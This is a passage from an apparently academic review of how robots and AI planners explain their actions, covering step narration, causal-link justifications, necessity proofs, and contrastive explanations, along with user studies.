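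Perera and Veloso started with an empty store and gave the robot 133 questions written by 20 people. It understood five of the last seven without asking for help or making a mistake. The robot still depends on human labelling, but users label one phrase at a time, when they need it. This works when a user can explain a name, for example by saying whose office a room is. It would not help with the missing kitchen, because a listener who doesn't know that the robot passed a kitchen has no reason to mention one.

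### A humanoid in a kitchen

Zhu, Perera and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, extended narration beyond routes to manipulation steps. Their robot, ARMAR-III, is a humanoid with two arms that can grasp objects, pour and wipe the table. While it works, a program records events, with their times and places, in what they call an episodic memory. The plan supplies step names, such as "grasp" or "pour", from a list of ten. The sensors record how the base and hands move and when a hand closes or opens.

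The program uses three maps to turn coordinates into words. One contains fixed furniture, another contains marks that people have defined on the furniture, such as the table centre or the fridge handle, and the third tracks objects the robot can move. The program names each position after the nearest landmark, if it is close enough.

In one example, the robot's base moved from (3409.55, 7100.15) to (2932.31, 5618.54), in millimetres. The sideboard is at (3400, 7000), about 10 centimetres from the starting point, so the robot says it started near the sideboard. The distance moved is √(477.24² + 1481.61²) ≈ 1,557 millimetres, which the robot reports as "1.556575 meter".

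Zhu and colleagues keep abstraction and specificity but replace locality with a semantic level, which determines whether the robot describes the task, the steps of the plan or individual movements. The user's question determines which times and objects to cover. Narration of plan steps is short and easy to read, as in "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand," while narration of movements is full of numbers with six decimal places and internal names like "tableCorner1".

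The detailed version can also mislead. In one sentence, the robot reports that its right hand moved from the table centre to the table corner, "for a total of 44.345375 mm", but those two marks are 80 centimetres apart on Zhu and colleagues' map. The hand presumably crossed the line where the corner became the nearer mark, so the description makes a movement of about four centimetres sound like a reach across the table. Extra marks would reduce this error, but people have to place each one. They also have to adjust the furniture map and the templates to use the system in another kitchen.

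The record of what the hands did is also uncertain. The program assumes a grasp has happened when the finger joints bend more than a set amount in the closing direction, so fingers that close on the wrong thing could produce a false report, as with G0034.

Zhu and colleagues motivate their system with tasks that go wrong and leave people wondering what happened. But they tested it in a simulator, partly to rule out failures caused by inaccurate movement or perception. In the simulator, the robot turned through 223 degrees in exactly one second. The researchers judged the narrations themselves and found the more abstract ones more human-like. They did not test how the robot would describe a dropped cup, or whether a listener could tell from its account that something had gone wrong.

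Much of this narration doesn't require a planner. Any robot with suitable sensors, including one that runs an end-to-end policy, can record the position of its base, hands and fingers. It could truthfully report that it moved to the table and closed its right hand, and language models can now narrate sensor logs without handwritten templates. But a robot running an end-to-end policy has no list of named steps, so a program has to infer from the movements that the robot was clearing the table.

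## Saying why a step is in the plan

A list of steps doesn't show what each step is for. To explain a step's purpose, a program has to connect the step to a later one or to the goal, then put that connection into words, usually with "in order to" or "so that". More than fifty years ago, a program could already do this in a world of toy blocks.

### SHRDLU's tree of goals

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that takes typed English and controls a simulated hand, shown on a display screen, that moves blocks and pyramids around a table. In Winograd's sample conversation, a person asks SHRDLU to stack up two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid is sitting on the smaller red block, so SHRDLU first moves the pyramid out of the way.

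Later, the person asks SHRDLU why it picked up the pyramid, and it answers "to get rid of it". The person keeps asking why, and each answer names a larger goal than the one before: "to clean off the red cube", then "to put it on a large green cube", then to stack up the three blocks. The last answer is "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU has a procedure for each kind of goal, and these procedures call one another. To put one block on another, SHRDLU has to grasp the first block. To grasp it, SHRDLU has to clear its top, and to clear the top, it has to get rid of whatever is sitting there. SHRDLU plans the whole action before it moves anything. As it plans, the more important procedures each record a start time, an end time and a reason. The reason is the nearest recorded goal above the procedure in the tree of calls or, at the top of the tree, a special symbol meaning that the user asked.

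To answer "why?", SHRDLU finds the record of the action, looks up the goal it served and describes that goal with an infinitive. To answer "how?", it goes down the tree and lists the subgoals, using "by" and the "-ing" form of each verb. When the person asks why it dropped a block it never dropped, it finds no record and replies that it can't explain "a non-existent event".

These answers are faithful, because the goal in each one did lead SHRDLU to plan the action. But they don't explain why the goal required the action. SHRDLU cleaned off the red cube "to put it on a large green cube", yet a person could have moved the cube with the pyramid still on top. SHRDLU had to remove the pyramid because its hand grasps a block by the centre of its top surface. It apparently keeps no record of the grasp, so its answer omits the fact that made the cleaning necessary, which a causal link would contain.

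### Recovering the links from a finished plan

A planner that searches forward through states leaves only a list of actions, with no tree of goals. Stulp, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics*, give a short procedure that recovers the causal links from such a list:

1. Take each fact in the goal and search backwards through the plan for the latest action that has this fact as an effect. Link that action to the goal.
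2. Do the same for each precondition of the last action, searching only the actions before it.
3. Move back one action at a time and repeat this until the start of the plan.
4. If a search finds no producer, the fact was already true at the start.

The procedure looks for the latest producer because another action may have undone the work of an earlier one. For the letter errand, with the plan that uses corridor A, it finds these links:

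| Needed by | Fact | Latest producer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recipient has the letter | Hand over the letter |
| Hand over the letter | Robot in the office | Take corridor A |
| Hand over the letter | Robot holds the letter | Pick up the letter |
| Take corridor A | Robot in the mail room | Enter the mail room |
| Pick up the letter | Robot in the mail room | Enter the mail room |
| Pick up the letter | Letter in the mail room | None (true at the start) |
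| Enter the mail room | Robot at the dock | None (true at the start) |

The search for the step that produces "robot holds the letter" skips the corridor A step, which has no effect on the letter, and stops at the pick-up.

To explain a step, the program now follows the links forwards. For the pick-up, this gives "I am picking up the letter in order to hold it, so that I can hand it over, so that the recipient has it." Entering the mail room is harder to explain, because two later steps depend on it. The robot says it has come for the letter if the program follows the link to the pick-up, or that it is on its way to the office if the program follows the link to corridor A. Both explanations are true, but someone who heard only the second would think the robot was just passing through.

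Stulp and colleagues used this procedure on Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center, in an internal contest called the Green Button Challenge. When someone presses a green button, the robot has to say what it is doing, and when they press it again, it has to say why. In one example, Justin is turning a solar panel at a mock Martian solar farm. It explains that it is trying to align the panel for cleaning, so that it can wipe the panel, so that the panel will be clean. If the user presses the button again, it says, "I don't know. Nobody told me." This answer is accurate, because the goal came from outside the model, which contains no reason for it.

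If an action has several effects, Justin explains it by the one listed first in the model. Stulp and colleagues consider this the main effect and the others side effects. The explanation so depends on the order in which an engineer listed the effects. The rule also doesn't determine which reason to give for the letter robot entering the mail room, because both links involve the same effect. Stulp and colleagues mention that a program could instead follow the nearest or the farthest link. For the letter robot, the nearest link leads to the pick-up, which is probably the reason a listener would want.

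They also assume that every action contributes to the goal, since otherwise it would not be in the plan. But a planner that stops at the first plan that works may include wasted steps. A program can detect wasted steps that have no chain of links to the goal, but it will explain others as if they were useful. Suppose a robot drives from A to B and back to A before it picks something up at A. The drive back puts the robot where it must be for the pick-up, and the drive out makes the drive back possible, so both wasted steps have chains of links to the goal.

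Even a correct link may not tell the listener anything new. Fox and colleagues discuss a user who looks at a 12-action plan for two planetary rovers and asks why one rover took a rock sample. They call it naive to answer that the rover can then transmit the data, because the user can see this in such a short plan and more likely wants to know why the other rover didn't take the sample.

### Explanations as proofs

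*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) treats an explanation as a formal proof that a step belongs in the plan. The explanations are for people who carry out a computer's plan themselves and may question its advice. The planner combines causal links with a hierarchy of tasks, in which it replaces an abstract task such as "send the picture" with several smaller steps. A step can therefore be in the plan because it produces a fact that another step needs, or because it is part of a larger task, much as in SHRDLU's tree.

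In their notation, CR(s, p, s′) means that step s produces fact p for step s′. DR(s, m, s′) means that s became part of the plan when the planner used method m to break down task s′. Nec(s) means that s is necessary. Four rules say when a program may conclude this:

- CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s). The step produces part of the goal.
- CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s). The step produces something for another necessary step.
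- DR(s, m_top, top) ⇒ Nec(s). The original problem already included the step.
- DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s). The step is part of a necessary task.

In Seegebarth and colleagues' example, someone wants to email a picture from a phone and asks why they have to open the photo album. The proof starts from the task of sending the picture, which is necessary because it is part of the problem itself. Pressing "send by email" is necessary because it is part of that task. It requires a selected picture, and the user can select one only in the album, so opening the album is necessary too. In words, the user opens the album to select the picture, so that they can press "send by email", which is part of sending the picture.

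In a plan with hundreds of steps, a proof like this could involve dozens of links. Seegebarth and colleagues therefore add rules that pass links up the hierarchy. Selecting the picture belongs to the task "display the picture", and pressing the button belongs to "send the picture". The link between these two steps becomes a link between the two tasks, so the explanation can be that the user displays the picture in order to send it. The rules don't pass up links between steps within the same task. For example, pressing the button requires a recipient, but choosing one is also part of sending the picture.

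If the planner is sound, every explanation these rules produce is correct. The prototype found proofs within a few seconds. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a tool based on this work, translates the proofs into English or German. It can also explain why one action has to come before another.

However, Nec(s) means only that step s contributes to the goal in this plan, which is weaker than the word "necessary" suggests. Taking corridor A brings the robot to the office, where it must be for the handover that achieves the goal. The rules therefore imply that taking corridor A is necessary, although corridor B would also have worked. If the robot says "I have to take corridor A", a listener may wrongly conclude that there is no other way.

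### PlanVerb

To turn links into readable text, *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) adds a setting for explanations to the verbalization space. The program works with different planners and domains, as long as someone has tagged the actions. Each tag gives a verb, a subject and other parts that the program can build into a sentence. For a robot that moves between two points, the tag offers the verbs "go", "travel" and "move", and phrases for the robot's start and destination. An exclamation mark after the destination means that even the shortest version has to include it. The program picks among synonyms at random, and it conjugates the verb so that it can describe a plan before, during or after execution.

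Facts have tags too, which the program uses to name goals. It then adds reasons of two kinds, depending on how close together the linked actions are. Action *j* is an immediate justification of an earlier action *i* if *i* and every action between them have a causal link to *j*. If *i* has a causal link to *j* but some action between them does not, *j* is a deferred justification.

In the letter errand, the pick-up is an immediate justification for entering the mail room. Taking corridor A is a deferred justification for entering it, because the pick-up comes in between and doesn't make the corridor accessible. The handover is an immediate justification for both the pick-up and taking corridor A, since the robot must have the letter and be in the right place. The program typically uses "so" for an immediate justification and "which will allow me to later" for a deferred one, though it picks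 these phrases at random from a prepared set.

A user can choose between five levels of explanation:

| Level | What the text includes |
|---|---|
| E1 | Actions only, without reasons |
| E2 | Immediate justifications |
| E3 | Also deferred justifications that involve an action that achieves a goal |
| E4 | Also the goals that actions achieve |
| E5 | Also all other deferred justifications |

At level E4, the robot would explain the letter errand roughly like this: "I will enter the mail room so I can pick up the letter. I will take corridor A so I can hand over the letter to achieve the goal of the recipient having the letter."

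PlanVerb can also shorten a plan by merging repeated actions. If a robot grasps A, then B, then C, PlanVerb describes this as grasping A, B and C. It describes going from A to B, from B to C and from C to D as going from A to D, with or without listing the stops on the way. The program merges two actions only if they differ in one respect, such as which object the robot grasps. In a plan for several robots, it first separates each robot's actions, since one robot's trip might otherwise interrupt another's.

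One of Canal and colleagues' examples involves two office robots, the narrator and another called Tomo. In the summary, Tomo travels "from the kitchen shelf towards the kitchen counter (via coffee table)" so that it can leave the paper there "to achieve the goal of the paper being at the kitchen counter". The detailed version splits Tomo's trip in two and describes one of the narrator's trips in between. The wording is clear but stiff, partly because the program repeats "Tomo" where a person would say "it". Mellish and Evans' program could already use pronouns this way in 1989.

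Users can also ask about a single action. When someone asks why the robot goes to the kitchen, it first checks which of two trips they mean, then says it goes there to check the kitchen, find one person, locate another and move on to the desk. The answer includes every causal link of the action, so it gives as much weight to the trivial fact that the robot must be in the kitchen to leave it as to the search for people.

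### A survey of 42 readers

Canal and colleagues tested the text in an online survey of 42 people, more than half of whom were unfamiliar with task planning. Everyone read a detailed list of steps without reasons (level E1) and a summary with reasons (level E4), both describing the same plan, in which two robots did office jobs. About half read the list first, and the rest started with the summary. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions about why particular actions were in the plan.

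| | Steps without reasons | Summary with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About half of participants | More than 80% of participants |
| Best result on any one question | 61.90% | 97.62% |
| "Don't know" answers per question | 20–40% | At most 2.38% |
| Confidence in own answers (out of 7) | 4.11 | 5.67 |
| Ease of answering (out of 5) | 2.45 | 4.02 |
| Grammar (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.17 |

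With 42 participants, 2.38% is one person. For each question about the summary, then, at most one reader had no answer, compared with at least eight for each question about the bare list. The grammar ratings were almost the same, so better English can't explain the difference.

But the gain may not be due to the reasons alone, because the text with reasons was also a summary. It merged repeated actions and grouped each robot's actions together, which alone may have made the plan easier to follow. Some participants complained that the list of steps was too detailed, and a few said they would prefer a separate plan for each robot. The researchers would have needed a detailed text with reasons, or a summary without them, to separate the two effects.

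Even so, the reasons probably account for most of the gain. The questions were about why actions were in the plan, and only one of the texts included the reasons. That also made the test fairly easy, since readers of the summary could often find the answers in it. The survey shows that people understand these sentences and that about half can work out the reasons without them. It doesn't show whether the sentences help people predict what a robot will do next. Participants also wanted explanations that go beyond the connections between actions.

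### When "in order to" is wrong

All of these methods assume that if one action produces a fact that another needs, the robot took the first action for the sake of the second. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show that this is often untrue. The causal links can be correct while the sentences a program builds from them are wrong or incomplete. They give four kinds of example.

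In one example, a robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and keep coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. It serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty fridge, and serving the coke empties it, so the plan has a causal link from serving to refilling. A program that turns this link into a sentence will output that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge. But the empty fridge is an unwanted side effect of serving the coke, and the robot refills the fridge to correct it.

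Preferring links that lead directly to a goal solves this problem only in some cases. If having served the coke is a goal, the program can cite that as the reason for serving it. But Lindner and Olz give an example in which the robot's goal is to get paid for the coke. Serving it then doesn't achieve a goal directly. It makes two later actions possible, getting paid and refilling the fridge, and the preference for goals gives no basis for choosing between them.

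A tree like SHRDLU's would avoid the mistake because it would store serving and refilling under separate goals. Seegebarth and colleagues' rules allow the mistake because serving produces a precondition of refilling, and refilling achieves a goal. One valid proof therefore concludes that serving is necessary because it makes the refill possible. Serving is necessary, but the proof's reason is absurd, since the robot should serve the coke because someone asked for it.

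Lindner and Olz's second example has two actions that produce the same fact. A person orders coffee with water, and the robot's goals are to serve a drink, serve coffee and serve water. Both the coffee and the water count as a drink. The backward procedure links the drink goal to whichever the robot served last. If that was the water, the robot says that it served the water in order to serve a drink; otherwise, it says that it served the coffee for that reason. Nothing in the planning problem favors either order, so the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice. A person would know that the coffee is the drink and that the water comes with it, but the model doesn't include this.

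Sometimes the causal link that people would expect is missing. For example, a robot might pass very close to someone on its way to its destination and then apologise. Its goal is to reach the destination without leaving any breach of manners uncorrected. The robot can apologise at any time, so the apology has no preconditions, and no causal link can connect the close pass to it. The robot can say that it is apologising to make up for a breach, but it can't give the obvious answer, "because I passed too closely".

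The fourth problem is that an explanation can stop making sense when a program shortens it by skipping the middle of a chain. Skipping often works. A person turns on a coffee machine to be able to press the "brew" button, and presses the button to get coffee, so they turn on the machine to get coffee. But serving the coke makes the refill possible, and the refill puts coke in the fridge. If the program skips the refill, the robot will say that it serves coke so that there will be coke in the fridge.

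### Facts that make an action necessary

To fix some of these errors, Lindner and Olz separate facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. They call the second kind "demanders" and identify them with a counterfactual test. They suppose that a fact that is true just before an action were false, with everything else unchanged. If the robot could then skip the action and still reach the goal with some or all of the remaining steps, in the same order, the fact is a demander of that action. A precondition that isn't a demander is a "proper enabler".

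Just before the pick-up, the letter robot isn't holding the letter. If it were, it could take corridor A, hand over the letter and reach the goal without the pick-up, so not holding the letter is a demander. Borrajo and Veloso's repair procedure likewise drops the pick-up if the robot already has the letter. The letter is also in the mail room at this point. If it weren't, and nothing else changed, the robot could not deliver it with the remaining steps, so the letter's location only enables the pick-up.

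The test corrects the coke example. After the robot has served the coke, the fridge is empty. If it weren't, the robot would already have achieved both goals and could skip the refill. The empty fridge is therefore a demander, even though it is also a precondition. Lindner and Olz express such facts with "requires" instead of "enables", so the robot says that serving coke results in an empty fridge, "which requires refilling the fridge".

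It also fixes the explanation of the apology. If the robot had passed without a breach of manners, it would not have needed to say sorry, so the breach is a demander of the apology. A demander doesn't have to be a precondition, so the missing causal link no longer matters. The robot can now explain that passing closely caused a breach, which required it to say sorry.

Lindner and Olz implemented this on a TIAGo robot, which had to move from an office to a laboratory and keep the office protected from noise. The robot asks a person to open the door, drives through and asks someone to close it again. The last request has no preconditions, so causal links alone could not connect it to the earlier one. With the test, the robot can explain that it asked for the door to be closed because opening it had let in noise.

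The result depends on how the engineers word the goal. In another of Lindner and Olz's examples, a robot carries a chair from an office to a hallway. If its goal is to have the chair in the hallway, the fact that the chair is in the office only enables the move. If its goal is to get the chair out of the office, the same fact requires the move. That seems right, since the chair's location is a problem only in the second case. But engineers might choose either wording without expecting it to change what the robot says.

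These results suggest that explaining a planner's reasons takes more than translating them. The plan and its causal links don't distinguish "enables" from "requires". A program can tell them apart only by using the model to change one fact and check whether the remaining steps still reach the goal.

The test also takes more computation than finding causal links, because the program may have to try every selection of the remaining steps. Two remaining steps allow 2² = 4 selections, while 20 allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Lindner and Olz prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for all long plans. The program needed 120 milliseconds for TIAGo's three steps. Lindner and Olz concede that ordinary causal links work well in many settings and are the better choice there.

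The program can say that serving the coffee and serving the water both count as having served a drink, but it still needs outside knowledge to tell which of them the robot served for that purpose. Lindner and Olz also leave open when it is safe to skip the middle of a chain. Allowing this only where every link is an enabling one would rule out the sentence about the coke, but nobody has shown that this is enough in general. Long plans need such shortcuts most, but the test also takes longest on them. Lindner and Olz did not ask listeners whether they prefer the new sentences, some of which are laborious. For instance, the robot explains that the coke "is not served", which requires serving it.

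All of these methods assume that actions have the effects listed in the model. If the letter sometimes slips out of the gripper, the robot may have to pick it up twice, and the links in the original plan don't explain the second attempt. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) addresses settings like this, where the reasons for a robot's behaviour are spread over a sequence of decisions and the robot has to allow for noise and uncertainty.

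## Saying why the robot chose this plan over another

The letter robot takes corridor A instead of corridor B because A scores lower on its cost function. Causal links can explain why the robot enters the mail room, but not this choice, because either corridor would serve the goal equally well. With a collision counted as 10 minutes, corridor A (2 minutes, 0.05 chance of a collision) totals 2.5 minutes and corridor B (1 minute, 0.20 chance) totals 3. A program produces a contrastive explanation by comparing the two sums term by term. Corridor B would save 1 minute but add 0.15 to the chance of a collision, which counts as 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 minutes, so B is half a minute worse overall.

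### What the weight adds

Someone who knows the times and probabilities can learn part of this by watching the robot. If *k* is the weight on a collision, in minutes, the robot prefers A when 2 + 0.05*k* < 1 + 0.20*k*, or *k* > 1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7. An observer who sees the robot choose A can therefore infer that a collision counts for more than about 6.7 minutes, but not how much more.

Knowing the weight matters when circumstances change. Suppose someone clears a few boxes from corridor B and the chance of a collision there falls to 0.12. With a weight of 10, B's cost is now 2.2 and the robot switches to it. With a weight of 20, A's cost is 3 and B's is 3.4, so the robot stays with A. A person who knows that the weight is 10 can predict the switch, which they couldn't do just from watching the robot.

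Garlan's proposed explanation for these corridors gives both times and both probabilities, then concludes that the decrease in time "is not worth the increase in probability of collision". That conclusion restates the inequality in English, so a listener learns no more about the weight from it than from the choice itself. Marfil and colleagues distinguish local questions, about one decision, from global questions, about how the robot decides in general. Garlan's explanation answers the local question, but to answer the global one, the robot would have to add that it counts a collision as 10 minutes.

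### Two objectives and two routes

Why-Plan, the program in Korpan and Epstein's paper, answers the question "Why does your plan go this way?" It assumes that people ask because they would have planned with a different objective. In the main example, the robot wants to avoid crowds and the program supposes that the person wants the shortest path. It then works as follows:

1. It plans one route under the robot's objective R and another under the person's objective H.
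2. It scores both routes under both objectives, with lower scores being better.
3. It calculates how much worse the robot's route is for the person, D_H = H(robot's route) − H(person's route), and how the robot's route compares under its own objective, D_R = R(robot's route) − R(person's route).
4. It looks up a phrase for each difference and puts the phrases into a template.

Since each route is the best under its own objective, D_H can't be negative and D_R can't be positive. If both are zero, the robot says its route is just as short and equally crowded. If only D_H is zero, it says its route is less crowded. Otherwise it mentions both differences.

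In one case the difference in length, D_H, was 9.6 and the difference in crowding, D_R, was −6729. The program calls a difference in length between 1 and 10 "somewhat" and a difference in crowding of −1500 or lower "a lot". The robot therefore said that there might be a "somewhat shorter" way, but that it thought its own was "a lot less crowded". Korpan and Epstein ran a simulated robot to 40 destinations in an office measuring 60 by 90 metres. Why-Plan produced 3,327 explanations at an average of 4.9 milliseconds each, fast enough to have one ready wherever the robot was.

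The phrases depend on the intervals an engineer chooses. People have a rough idea of what "somewhat shorter" means, but a crowding score of 6,729 has no everyday meaning, and different intervals could have turned it into "somewhat less crowded". The score also includes distance, so even "less crowded" is a simplification.

The letter errand makes this problem worse. If the listener cares only about time, her route is corridor B, so D_H is 2 − 1 = 1 minute and D_R is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The robot can easily say that there is a quicker way, but it has no good adjective for the second difference because its score mixes minutes with collisions. "My route scores slightly better" would be accurate but almost useless. Why-Plan therefore suits a robot whose objective is mostly about one thing.

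The program also has to guess the person's objective. If a visitor asks because she expected the robot to stop at the printer, a remark about crowds doesn't answer her question. Korpan and Epstein also assume that the robot and the listener have the same information about distances and crowds, which leaves out listeners who are mistaken about the building.

### Alternatives that improve one thing

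Sukkerd and colleagues avoid guessing what the listener wants. Their planner looks for plans that a person with other priorities might reasonably choose, then says what each would gain and lose. For this, the modeller has to name the quantities that matter and record what affects them. The density of obstacles on a stretch of corridor affects collisions, for example, and the kind of area affects intrusiveness. The planner then describes three types of quantity in different ways:

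| Type of quantity | Example | What the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | The expected number is 0.8 |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | The expected time is 10 minutes |
| Non-standard measurement | Intrusiveness | Non-intrusive at 5 locations, somewhat intrusive at 2 |

The scale for intrusiveness is invented, so a total penalty of 7 would mean nothing to a listener. Sukkerd and colleagues instead have the robot report how many locations fall under each description.

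To find an alternative, the program requires a better value for one quantity, such as travel time, than the chosen plan achieves. It then solves the planning problem again, using an objective that depends mostly on the other quantities. The resulting plan improves travel time while worsening the other quantities as little as possible. The program looks only for Pareto-optimal alternatives, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. If no plan can improve a quantity, the robot says that the quantity already has its best possible value.

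Suppose the building had two more corridors, C and D. Corridor C takes 3 minutes with a 0.10 chance of a collision. A is both faster and safer, so comparing it with C would not show the robot's priorities. Corridor D takes 4 minutes with a 0.01 chance of a collision. It is slower than A but safer, so the robot would mention it alongside B. For corridor B, the template produces something like this: "I could reduce the travel time to 1 minute by taking corridor B instead. However, this would increase the expected number of collisions to 0.2. I decided not to do that because the shorter time is not worth the extra collisions."

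A second comparison, with D, tells the listener more. Because the robot rejected D, the listener can infer that 2 + 0.05*k* < 4 + 0.01*k*, so *k* is less than 50. Together with the comparison with B, this puts the weight between 6.7 and 50 minutes. That is still a wide range, but the listener now knows that there is a limit to the delay the robot will accept to avoid a collision.

The program must also decide how much an alternative should differ from the chosen plan. An alternative that saves only two seconds would satisfy the requirement but teach the listener very little. Sukkerd and colleagues let the modeller set a larger improvement as a target, with a penalty if the alternative falls short. They leave open how to choose the target and the penalty.

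### A test with 99 people

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations by asking people whether a robot's route was the best for them. They recruited 106 participants online and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel time, and judged three routes for a robot delivering a package. The route was optimal for the participant's priorities in half of the 48 questions, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities.

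All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the treatment group also saw explanations with one to three alternatives, and the 49 in the control group did not. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). They also raised participants' confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

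Sukkerd and colleagues describe the first result as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. Their regression coefficients imply the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant on a typical question:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shares the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has other priorities | 44% | 75% |

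The 44% is worse than guessing because people without explanations tended to accept the robot's route. They were also about as confident when the robot's priorities differed from their own as when the priorities matched. Explanations helped most when priorities differed, though a quarter of answers would still be wrong in that case.

The study can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the alternatives. Participants had to work out the dollar cost of the robot's route, and they could use a calculator. Those in the treatment group could do the same sum for each alternative and see whether one was cheaper. They might have done just as well with a bare table of alternatives and no "I decided not to". The test also gave people exact priorities, which few robot owners could state. Still, the result supports the use of explicit cost functions, because the program can't find the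 alternatives without one.

### The fewest terms that settle the choice

A full comparison becomes tedious when it involves many quantities. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, look for the shortest explanation that still proves the chosen action best. Their method is for planners that account for chance. To evaluate an action, such a planner multiplies the expected frequency of each outcome by how much that outcome is worth, then adds the products. Each product can be one term of an explanation.

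The program ranks the terms by how much they contribute and adds them one at a time. For every term it leaves out, it assumes the worst possible reward. It stops when the total is still at least as high as the value of every other action. Here is an example for the two corridors, with invented values and with outcomes to seek in place of costs to avoid:

| Outcome | Worth | Corridor A | Corridor B |
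|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 10 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.80 × 10 = 8 |
| Arrival on time | 5 | 0.80 × 5 = 4 | 1.00 × 5 = 5 |
| No private offices on the way | 2 | 1.00 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Total | | 15.5 | 13 |

The first term gives A 9.5, which is less than B's 13. The second brings A to 13.5, which is more than B's 13 even if the third counts as zero. The robot therefore cites avoiding collisions and arriving on time, and leaves out the offices.

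This proves that A is better but explains the choice badly. Corridor B is better for arriving on time, so punctuality is a reason against A. The largest difference in A's favour comes from the offices, which the explanation omits. The method picks the terms that make A good, which may not be the terms that make it better than B. One of Khan and colleagues' examples has a similar weakness. It recommends two courses because they give a student a 0.86 expected frequency of completing the degree requirements, "which is as high as any other action".

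The explanations are short. Khan and colleagues tried the method on a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. The model has 19 possible terms, but no explanation needed more than six in 382 randomly generated situations. In a system that advises students on courses, one or two of the four possible terms were enough. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. Generating an explanation took about 1 second for course advice and 4 seconds for handwashing, on a laptop of the time and with the best policy already computed.

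Khan and colleagues then showed course recommendations to 37 students, who each judged three of the program's explanations. In 59% of the 111 answers, students said they understood the explanation without further information. They initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those cases. Most of the remaining disagreements came from things the model left out, such as a student's interests, so no explanation drawn from the model could have settled them.

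Students also kept asking why one choice was better than another. Khan and colleagues extended the program to answer by giving the figures for the same terms under the student's preferred action. In the corridor example, the listener would learn that B is more punctual, but still wouldn't learn about the offices. A program that ranked the differences between the two sets of figures would mention the offices first.

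### Rules that come before other rules

Some priorities are hard to express as an exchange rate. Most owners would not want their robot to shoplift a watch, however valuable it was. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives a planner rules in temporal logic, each with a priority and a weight. The planner uses the weights to trade rules of equal priority against one another, but it never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy any number of lower-priority ones.

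Their shopping robot has the two rules described earlier, one to leave with as many objects as possible and one against taking unpaid goods. The rule against shoplifting has the higher priority. When someone asks why something happened, the program goes through three steps:

1. It checks that the thing did happen. If someone asks why the robot bought nothing, it replies, "I bought the glasses."
2. It checks whether the robot could have avoided it. The robot can't afford both objects, so when someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it says that this was impossible.
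3. It plans again with the opposite as the most important rule of all, and compares which rules the two plans break.

The third step produces the answer to "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" The robot says that it could have, "but that would have violated more important rules". The person can then ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

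These answers are easier to understand than a weight of 10, partly because people already talk about rules this way. But strict priorities can be too rigid. If avoiding collisions had a higher priority than saving time, the letter robot would accept an hour's detour to reduce its risk from 0.05 to 0.049. "Safety comes first" would be a simple and faithful explanation of that robot's choice, but most owners who say it don't mean it so literally.

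The explanation method also requires a world without chance, so it couldn't handle the corridors as they stand. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, and in slides on the same work Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". In an earlier user study, participants favoured the wording of Kasenberg and colleagues' dialogues over two alternatives. All three versions used the same explanation algorithm, so the study doesn't show that the algorithm helped.

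### Comparing with what the listener expected

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tests whether people want contrastive answers. It studies belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that reach a goal by choosing among prepared plans. These programs rank their options without weighting them. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

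Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once a full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. He then analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Some saw full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none.

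People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, out of 5. But neither kind raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. These results look less encouraging than Sukkerd and colleagues', but the two studies measured different things. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants were given a decision to check against an alternative, whereas Winikoff's were asked how they felt about a system that was working properly.

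When Winikoff showed people both kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. The choice of alternative may explain the difference. In one scenario, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. Readers who had never expected the robot to toss the pancake learned why it used a spatula, but not that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

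In related work from Garlan's group, a user can point to another route and ask "Why not?", and the program adds the request to the planning problem as a constraint. Requests can describe behaviour over time, such as waiting until somebody moves an obstacle. The user can then refine the question and ask again.

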